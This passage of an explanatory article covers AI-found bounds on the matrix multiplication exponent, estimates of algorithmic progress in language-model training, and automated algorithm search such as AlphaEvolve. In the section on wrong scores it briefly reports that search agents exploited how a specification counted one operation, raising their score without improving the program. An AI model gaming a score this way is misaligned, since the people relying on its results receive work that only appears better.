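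After that, progress nearly stopped. Three records between 2012 and 2021 lowered the exponent from 2.3728642 to 2.3728596, according to *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026). By 2025 the record was 2.371339. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177 with the help of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for algorithms (*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*). For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, all the progress since 1990 would save about 4 percent of the work.

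Nobody uses these methods, because their overheads are far too large. They save work only after cutting a matrix into an astronomical number of blocks. At n = 10,000, an n^2.37 method is slower than Strassen's if its constant factor is more than about 60 times as large, and the real factor is vastly greater. Computer scientists call such algorithms "galactic" because they would be faster only on inputs too large to exist on Earth.

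Specialists also knew that their main method, the laser method, had little room left for improvement. *Matrix Multiplication*, an August 2026 entry in an online list of open problems, cites a 2015 proof that the usual way of applying the method can't lower the bound on ω below 2.3725. Even broad generalisations of it can't get below about 2.3078. Yet many researchers believed that ω was 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and that it was hard to distinguish scientific from wishful thinking on this question.

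### OpenAI's bound of October 2026

On 2 October 2026 OpenAI completed a manuscript, written by an internal AI model, which proves that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. (A companion manuscript proves a weaker bound of 2.258. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* gives OpenAI's October figure as 2.371177, but that was the record the new bound replaced.)

The proof replaces matrices with polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + 5z². Polynomials are useful because multiplying one with a coefficients by one with b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications of numbers, instead of the ab that one learns at school. Rafael Pass found an elementary version of the argument, which he explains step by step. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, starts with one polynomial A that a program has to multiply by many others, P₁, P₂ and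 so on up to P₍c+1₎. The program first combines neighbours:

Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁, for j from 1 to c.

The program multiplies A by each of the c combinations, shifts the jth result by j − 1 powers of z, and adds the shifted results. The middle terms cancel, leaving AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c+1₎. If c is large enough, these two products occupy separate powers of z, so the program can read off both and find the remaining products by subtraction.

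So far the program has obtained c + 1 products with c multiplications, but each combination is one coefficient longer than the polynomials it started with, which cancels the saving. However, there is a gap of unused powers of z between AP₁ and AP₍c+1₎. The program can use this gap to compute the middle part of one more product, with Bini's ε keeping it apart from the others. It now gets c + 2 results from c multiplications, without lengthening the combinations any further. Repeating the trick in many variables, Pass reaches every exponent above

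(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

For c = 10 this is 2.367, slightly better than the best bound from 36 years of refining the laser method. For c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

Other mathematicians have confirmed this result with their own proofs. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extends it from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the four arithmetic operations. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a third version that uses an idea of Coppersmith and Winograd's. OpenAI's own 13-page proof has a Lean certificate, but unlike Pass's proof, it gives no actual algorithm (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026).

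Amanov and colleagues also showed that multiplying an n-by-√n matrix by a √n-by-n matrix takes barely more than n² steps. No algorithm can do much better, because the product has n² entries.

This is strong evidence that a lack of ideas held back the theory. Bini's ε, Schönhage's combined products and the theory of tensors that OpenAI's proof relies on all date from the 1970s and 1980s. Since a person can also check Pass's central trick with pencil and paper, no faster computer was necessary. But only a small group of specialists worked on the exponent, and most were refining the same method. A few more mathematicians with different habits might have found the new approach, or it may be hard for people to find.

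The new method doesn't give anyone faster code. Pass calls the constants in his algorithm "enormous", and thezvi reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody had yet found a case where the new method was faster in practice. Even if its overhead were only a factor of a million, it would beat the ordinary method only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, and storing one such matrix would take about 80,000 terabytes.

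### The claim that no method can do better

The October proof left open the possibility of a lower exponent. Amanov and colleagues showed only that its ingredients can't lead below 9/4. On 24 November, OpenAI posted a 111-page manuscript, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, alongside the linear programming papers. It argues that ω is also at least 9/4. Some news reports confused the two results, but IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) correctly dates the upper bound to October and the lower bound to November.

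The manuscript also gives a lower bound for each size of matrix: for n of 2 or more, any exact procedure built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions it uses. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, the bound is 67 million, compared with 69 billion for the ordinary method. If the bound is right, no algorithm can reduce the number of multiplications at that size by more than a factor of 1,024. Leiserson and colleagues achieved a speedup about 60 times as large as that without changing the algorithm.

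The lower bound is very weak for small matrices. For 4-by-4 matrices it is only 12 multiplications, whereas Strassen's formulas use 49 and a method that AlphaEvolve found in 2025 uses 48.

According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the surprise was that anyone could prove an exponent above 2, whatever its exact value. Proving a lower bound means ruling out every possible algorithm, whereas an upper bound needs only one good algorithm. Kasanmascheff outlines the OpenAI model's proof in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. The proof begins with a network that checks a list for repeated items by sorting it and comparing neighbours. If matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, the formulas for doing so could also be used to compress many such networks into one. Repeated compression would then produce a network smaller than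 the minimum the model had proved for the same task, which is impossible, so the exponent cannot be below 9/4.

The bound covers only exact methods for arbitrary matrices. A program may be able to do better if small errors are acceptable or most of the entries are known to be zero. Randomness can also speed up checking whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. One can pick a random list of numbers v, compute Bv, multiply A by the result and compare that with Cv. This takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong product is very unlikely to pass. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic Exponent* (2026) finds that checking without randomness has the same exponent as the multiplication itself. So if ω is 9/4, a random check of large matrices takes fewer operations than any check that is certain to be right.

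The November release also includes a result on the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. For N samples, the standard fast method takes about N log N steps. OpenAI's model produced a claimed method that comes arbitrarily close to N√(log N) steps, and a claimed proof that no circuit of additions with fixed weights can do better than a constant times that amount. For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and √(log₂ N) is about 4.5, so even a method that reached the limit would reduce the number of steps by less than a factor of five, before overheads.

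### A circuit bound that OpenAI did not announce

Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that the list-checking step might matter more than the result about matrices. The step concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. All digital chips consist of such gates, so the number of gates a task needs is a basic measure of its difficulty.

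Most functions of n bits need exponentially many gates, but proving this for any particular function is extremely hard. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that the best earlier lower bound for an explicitly defined function was about 3.1n gates, or 3.5n in a recent preprint. Williams described proving a bound above a fixed multiple of n as practically a black hole for research since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg reports that Zamir and Williams read OpenAI's proof as showing that checking a list for repeats needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive constant a.

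The numerical gain is small. If a were one tenth, then (log n)ᵃ would be about 1.35 for a million bits, and 3.5n would remain the stronger bound at every practical size. The result is also very far from settling P versus NP. Proving that SAT needs circuits larger than any polynomial would be enough to show that no quick method exists for it, but the problem here, checking a list for repeats, is easy. According to Infobae, Zamir nevertheless told New Scientist that the chance of somebody eventually resolving P versus NP may have risen from 1 percent to 5 percent. Williams could not yet explain exactly how the method works, but he regards it as an entirely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation.

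Better ways of proving lower bounds would also help to show whether a better algorithm is impossible or just hasn't been found. If such proofs became routine, people would know when to stop looking for one.

OpenAI had not presented the circuit bound as a separate result, and Zamir doesn't know whether anyone there read the manuscript closely before posting it. He found the manuscript long, confusing and badly written. An AI model had produced the proof, but people had to read it to recognise what it contained.

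### What people and computers had checked by 4 December

| Claim | Lean certificate | Outside mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| ω is at most 9/4 | Yes, for complex numbers | Three groups published their own proofs |
| ω is at least 9/4 | Yes | No published review by 26 November |
| Multiplying n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions | No | No published review by 26 November |
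| Checking a list for repeats takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates | Not separately | Zamir is confident that it is correct, but nobody has formally reviewed it |

Sources disagree on whether the Lean certificate for the lower bound covers methods that use division. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reported the day after the release that it covered only methods without division, but Kasanmascheff later wrote that it covers division too. Three separate proof checkers accepted the version without division in an audit that Carlos Toledo organised with the help of AI. The difference probably matters little, since Strassen showed in the 1970s that division doesn't help much with calculations of this kind.

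The circuit bound is probably correct if the exponent is. The contradiction in the proof depends on some form of the bound, and Zamir says that extending that form to ordinary Boolean circuits takes little extra mathematics. A separate preprint on the circuit bound appeared on 4 December, but it has not been peer reviewed either.

OpenAI's warning about its unchecked manuscripts has already proved justified. According to Xataka, OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts because of a sign error. Thezvi adds that the three were among those without Lean proofs.

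In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun posted a preprint arguing that ω is exactly 2, and *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* makes the same claim. If OpenAI's Lean certificate is sound and its formal statement matches the intended theorem, any such argument contains a mistake.

If the lower bound survives, researchers failed for decades to find a method with exponent 2.25, and many of them hoped for one with exponent 2, which can't exist. Any remaining gains would have to come from smaller overheads, better use of hardware or an easier version of the problem.

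### The unknown cost of the discovery

Thezvi reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release and that each solution it found took an average of three hours of computing. This average does not establish that the model needed little computing to do what mathematicians could not, because three hours on ten thousand chips is far more computing than three hours on one. The average also leaves out the problems the model failed to solve and the computing used to train it.

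The lower bound evidently took longer. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model had been working on it since the October release, seven weeks earlier. OpenAI has given a price for comparable work only once, for a set of ten results in August. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the text its model generated in finding those solutions would have cost customers about $2,000. OpenAI has published no such figure for the November result, which could have cost a few thousand dollars or many millions. If it cost millions, computing power would have been a large part of what it took to find the proof.

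## Training language models

Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, and nobody has found a practical way to do that in far fewer steps. Yet by most estimates, the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls several-fold every year. Much of the measured gain may come from bigger computers or better data rather than better programming.

### How researchers measure the gain

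A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, start out random. In training, a computer runs the model on a huge body of text and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. With N parameters and D tokens of text, this takes about 6ND operations. Researchers often judge a trained model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text not used in training. A model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200 at a loss of 5.3 and about 1 in 80 at a loss of 4.4.

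Algorithmic progress here means a reduction in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed loss or test score. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the resulting gain in efficiency. If a laboratory uses 10²⁴ operations and its methods are three times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁴ operations, because last year's methods would have needed that many to produce an equally good model.

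Almost all the estimates count any improvement that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress. This includes improvement from better training text and from anything else the researchers did not measure.

### Estimates from 3 to 20 times a year

In a 2026 survey for Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, Anson Ho compared the main estimates, including some from work he had led. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, used data on more than 200 models to fit a statistical model relating a language model's loss to its size, the amount of training text and the date. Their 2025 study combined many tests into one scale of capability. The survey also covers studies by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill and colleagues.

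| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative fit | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own judgement, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The last two ranges are 80 percent intervals and the others are 95 percent intervals. Ho's figure of 10 includes post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the initial learning from text, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Ho admits that his judgement might change from day to day.

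Some of these studies use a simpler method than a statistical fit. They pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast the required compute fell. With only a few models at each level, the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give a 244-million-fold gain.

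Whitfill pointed out a more basic problem with the 2024 fit, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and a year of better software adds another 10. The true gain in efficiency is then tenfold. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best software, models with ten times as much compute might score 20 points higher. The fit would attribute all 20 points to compute, so the year's 10 points would count as a gain of only 3.2-fold. If the laboratories with the least compute have the best software, the difference might be only 5 points, and the same year would look like a hundredfold gain. By Whitfill's calculation, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the 2024 estimate.

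Agreement between estimates is also less reassuring than it looks. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which imply that the required computation halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the 2024 fit, the second is a guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the third comes from the falling price of models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Progress was similarly fast in image recognition, where the data are somewhat better. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, found that better algorithms there had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

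Measuring progress against a fixed target avoids some of these statistical problems. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026, which is also about 2.5 times a year. The paper credits the whole fall to algorithms but gives the figure in a footnote without citing a source. If part of the fall comes from faster chips, the figure overstates the gain from programming.

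### Old parts in a new model

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart but are recognisably the same kind of program. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold between them, and Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain so large a gain.

The 2024 fit implied that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by experiment. They took a small modern model with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

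| Newer method | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters, instead of simple gradient descent | 1.87 |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer of the model instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary encoding of word order instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | less than 1.05 |

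Even these modest figures exaggerate the gains when multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" model with four old parts at once. Based on the separate results, the modern version should have been 3.43 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. An old part that worked well with other old parts can do badly in a model designed around its replacement. They compare this to a Model T's engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in the original.

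They also considered improvements they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, seemed to give a gain of about 2-fold. Together, the experiments and the published results explained a gain of less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

### Two changes that matter more at large scale

Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size memory. The transformer, which replaced it, can look back directly at every earlier token. During training, it processes all the tokens in a passage in parallel, which suits graphics processors.

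Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers. To reach the same loss as a modern transformer, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation at about 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. The retro transformer stayed close behind the modern one at every size. The benefit of switching from LSTMs to transformers therefore grew with scale, while the later refinements seem to have helped about the same amount at any scale.

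A second scale-dependent change was in how to divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. With a hundred times as much compute, their rule makes the model 29 times larger and uses only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, or tenfold each in this example, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 7 at 10²³ and 46 at 10²⁵.

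They estimated a total gain of 21,400-fold at 2 × 10²³ operations, their figure for the largest training runs of 2025. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla rule a factor of nearly 10. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 91 percent of the gain.

### How far the line has to stretch

The largest models in these experiments used a tiny fraction of 10²³ operations. As compute rose 30-fold, from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, the transformer's advantage grew about fourfold, or about 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. Reaching 10²³ takes about six and a half more tenfold increases, so if the advantage keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches 26 × 2.6^6.5, or about 13,000.

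That result depends heavily on the growth rate. If each tenfold increase multiplied the advantage by 2.2 instead, the transformer would be about 4,400 times as efficient at 10²³, and if it multiplied the advantage by 3.0, about 33,000 times. The two measurements are one and a half tenfold increases apart, and the line extends more than four times that distance beyond them.

A revised version of the study puts the two measured ratios at 7.9 and 29, and lowers the total gain up to 2023 from 6,930 to 3,360. The total is still sensitive to the difference between the two slopes, ranging from 485 to 35,860 when that difference changes by a quarter in either direction. Scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range, so the conclusion about the source of the gain is more reliable than the total.

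The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching off dropout, a standard precaution against memorising the training text, improved a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They concede that better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope. Some earlier studies found that a model's design made little difference to how fast it improves with more data, although one on speech recognition also found a steeper slope for transformers. The final experiments for the revised version took three days on eight graphics processors, so someone with a modest budget could test the result at a much larger scale.

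If the finding holds, it changes what a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means. If nobody improved the transformer but laboratories kept training larger ones, efficiency would still rise by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but not relative to the previous year's transformer. This is because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the model. A standard estimate would count this gain as algorithmic progress, even though it came from buying more chips. In a two-by-two test, the gain would appear as the interaction between program and machine.

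Progress on small models should then have been slow. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' rates as about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest. At 1.5 times a year, seven years would give a 17-fold gain, far short of the 700-fold fall for GPT-2. GPT-2 was larger than any model in the experiments, which may explain part of the difference. The GPT-2 figure also depends on training time. FlashAttention, for example, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, so it would help reach the GPT-2 target but add nothing to Gundlach and colleagues' totals.

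### Better data as the main cause

The switch from LSTMs can't explain gains between one transformer and another. GPT-3 (2020) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) are both transformers and took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho estimates that this comparison implies a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks most such gains come from data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares the Chinese model Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their designs practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better on standard tests. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages. Qwen3's also included huge numbers of artificial problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, written to resemble the tasks used to judge models. Millidge adds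 that Llama 2 probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which the tests don't cover.

He argued from experience, without measurements, but he proposed a way to get them. Researchers could run the two-by-two test with data in place of machines, training an old and a new design on both old and new data with the same compute each time.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. The newest text made training 12.0 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about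 15-fold over six years. This is well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two, because the separate gains overlap, as they did with Gundlach and colleagues' replacement parts.

This result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of text and compared losses, so their experiments couldn't detect the benefit of better data. Patel and Han used test scores, which improve when the training text resembles the test. They also compared only transformers, so they couldn't detect a scale-dependent gain over LSTMs. Better data therefore probably explains a larger share of the estimates based on test scores than of the 22,000-fold figure, which is based on loss.

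Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Poor training text does real harm to a small model because its capacity is limited. A large model can still learn from the good parts of mediocre text, and strict filtering might leave it with too little training data. Their 2025 training text was also mostly a better selection from the same public web pages, and selection can improve only so far.

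Whether better data counts as human ingenuity depends on how laboratories get it. They pay specialists, including doctors and people with PhDs, to write questions and worked answers, which is skilled work but not really programming. Filtering web text takes programming and many trial runs. Some data comes from larger models, in which case the gain is partly stored computation, like the neural network in Stockfish. DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities for about 3 percent of the training compute. This is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only if the comparison excludes the compute used to train BERT in the first place.

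Data may better explain the most recent progress. Epoch AI observed in a February 2026 survey that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations would have added little during that year.

### Methods that waited for larger machines

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is the best-known case of an idea that arrived before the hardware for it. By the late 1980s researchers knew how to train such networks by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error. The LSTM, a type of neural network, dates from 1997. Neural networks took over image recognition only after 2012, when AlexNet won a major contest after training on two graphics cards. This looks like Hanson's second mechanism, in which people know a better method but lack the computing power to use it. But AlexNet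 also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected in the 1980s, and its designers added refinements.

The same might have happened to the transformer if someone had invented it earlier. If we extend Gundlach and colleagues' line downward, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM disappears at around 10¹³ operations. A personal computer of 1997, at about 100 million operations a second, would have needed more than a day to perform that many. Someone who tried a transformer on such a machine could easily have seen no benefit and dropped the idea. This calculation is rough, but it extends the line much less far than reaching 10²³ does.

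Ho gives two later examples: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to reason at length before answering. Both would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but they became important with much larger models. Someone could have had either idea earlier, but without larger models nobody could have shown that it worked.

Laboratories also needed research to make use of larger machines. Patel and Han think better model designs helped more by making larger training runs possible than by saving operations. As models grew, training runs became unstable, memory ran out and communication between chips became too slow. Much research went into removing these obstacles. Estimates of efficiency hardly capture this work, just as solver speed-ups leave out the problems that old programs never finished.

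Small tests can also make a bad idea look good. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Kaplan's rule for dividing a training budget is a well-documented example. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to his use of small models, for which leaving some parameters out of the count distorted the trend. The rule wastes little of the budget at 10²⁰ operations but most of it at 10²³. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find the better rule, though they needed no new kind of model or faster chip.

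## Automated search for better algorithms

The DeepMind researchers who corrected Kaplan's rule chose which models to train and interpreted the results themselves. In automated algorithm search, a program does much of this work by proposing algorithms, running them to score them, and building on the best.

### How the search loop works

Suppose the task is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with side length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. One easy arrangement is a five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1, plus a tiny circle in one of the gaps, for a total of 2.54. The best total people had found by hand or with ordinary software was 2.634.

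The user supplies a description of the problem, a scoring program and a starting program, which can simply print the grid. The search system puts the description and some of the better programs found so far into a prompt for a language model. The model proposes a change to the code, such as staggering the rows or enlarging each circle until it touches a neighbour. The scoring program runs the new version, checks all 325 pairs of circles for overlaps and adds up the radii. The system stores valid programs that score well, and later rounds can build on them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

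A system that always built on its single best program could get stuck. For example, it would pass over staggered rows if they scored worse than the grid at first, even though they might score better after a few adjustments. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two common remedies. One is to run several separate populations of programs, called islands. The other is to keep the best program of each kind, for example the best short one and the best long one.

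The search can work even if few of the language model's proposals are improvements, as long as scoring is fast. If one proposal in a thousand is an improvement and scoring each one takes a second, a single processor finds an improvement about every 17 minutes. If scoring takes a day, finding one takes almost three years.

### When the score is slow, wrong or missing

Testing ideas can cost more than generating them. When SATLUTION rewrote SAT solvers, testing cost five to seven times as much as the language models did. One response is to reject weak ideas before running them. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on reviewers' ratings of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, then used it to filter a search system's ideas. On new papers, the model correctly predicted whether the ratings were favorable 72 percent of the time, compared with 65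 percent for human annotators. In a test, the filter rejected 151 ideas. Of these, 108 led to programs that failed to run, but the other 43 ran successfully, so the filter also discarded some usable ideas.

A wrong score is worse than one that is slow to compute, because the search will find whatever the score rewards. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, describe agents that exploited how a specification counted one type of operation. This improved their score without improving the program, and the specification had to change. Even without such loopholes, writing a good score takes skill. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used Google DeepMind's search system AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

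Many problems have no automatic score. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research, on 700 open problems. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and another part of the same system checked them. People could clearly grade 200 of the answers. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that 137 of them were wrong and only 6.5 percent were useful. A checker that makes the same kinds of mistakes as the proposer can't reject wrong answers as reliably as the overlap test does for circles.

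### From superoptimisers to FunSearch

Early automated search used almost no judgement. A superoptimiser, which Massalin introduced in 1987, tries every short sequence of machine instructions until it finds the shortest one that does a given job. It found some sequences that surprised experienced programmers, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. With 100 possible instructions, there are 100 million four-instruction programs. A computer testing a million a second can try them all in under two minutes, but it would need more than 300 years to try every eight-instruction program.

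DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) learned which candidates to try, much as AlphaGo Zero learned which moves to examine. It treated matrix multiplication as a game that starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers encoding the rules for multiplying matrices of a given size. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the aim is to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. Strassen's seven multiplications for 2-by-2 matrices are a seven-move solution. For 4-by-4 matrices, AlphaTensor beat Strassen's 49 multiplications only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

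AlphaTensor could only work on problems that researchers could turn into this game. FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, used a language model to write ordinary code, so it could work on any problem that had a suitable scoring program. It rewrote one short function inside a program that people had written. Among other results, it found an unusually large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line.

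FunSearch used millions of proposals from its language model. AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, had stronger models and could rewrite whole programs, and it typically needed only thousands of proposals. A system that makes better proposals therefore needs less computing power, just as a better chess program needs to examine fewer positions.

### What AlphaEvolve found

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a fast language model to produce many ideas and a more capable one for better suggestions. Its best-known result is a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve improved a numerical search program, which then found the 48 products. The improvement took 15 successive changes to the code, including changes to how the program started and how it measured its own errors.

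People had failed to find this result for 56 years, but it saves little work. Applied recursively to 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, it reduces the number of multiplications from 282 million to 255 million, about 10 percent.

The company also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. Most of these experiments took hours to set up, while some other users needed months.

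Google gained more from applying AlphaEvolve to routine engineering. It found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. That is a lot of computers, but if hardware halves in price every two years, the rate Hanson quoted, the same money buys 0.7 percent more computing after about a week.

AlphaEvolve also sped up kernels, which are small pieces of code that a program runs over and over. One kernel multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. AlphaEvolve made it 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also made another kernel, FlashAttention, up to 32.5 percent faster. This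 kind of tuning took AlphaEvolve days instead of the weeks engineers would have needed.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had also found better rules for what to delete from a computer's fast memory when it fills up. It took two days to do what had previously taken people months. In such cases, Google's engineers could probably have found a better program themselves but had more valuable things to do. The limit was programming effort, and computing power replaced some of it.

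All these figures come from the company, which chose which successes to publish. But outsiders have reproduced the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

The search loop seems better at improving an approach than at replacing one. AlphaEvolve helped lower the exponent of matrix multiplication only slightly, whereas the drop to 9/4 came from a different kind of argument. A loop that keeps programs according to their scores tends to discard a new approach that performs badly until all its parts are in place.

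### Quantum programs that nobody can run yet

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For some problems, these computers need far fewer steps than ordinary ones. Nobody has yet built one large enough for the most useful programs, and ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted cases. Because a search loop therefore can't score most quantum programs by running them, Shirobokov and colleagues at Google scored them with proofs.

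For each task, researchers wrote a specification in Lean that defined what the program had to do and how to count the computation it used. They left blanks for the program, the amount of computation and the proofs of both. Teams of agents running a Gemini 4 model filled in the blanks. A separate checker then confirmed that the proofs were valid and that the agents hadn't changed the task. The teams shared verified programs and notes on dead ends. Agents from each team also met in a virtual conference every four hours to compare proposals, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026).

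The measure of resource use for most tasks was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates. According to Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos* (2026), T gates are usually among the most resource-intensive operations on an error-corrected quantum computer.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing an arcsine | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
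| Simulating a particle in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Simulating a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The agents also improved a method for searching an unsorted list with many queries at once, reducing the number of query rounds by a factor of up to 2.57.

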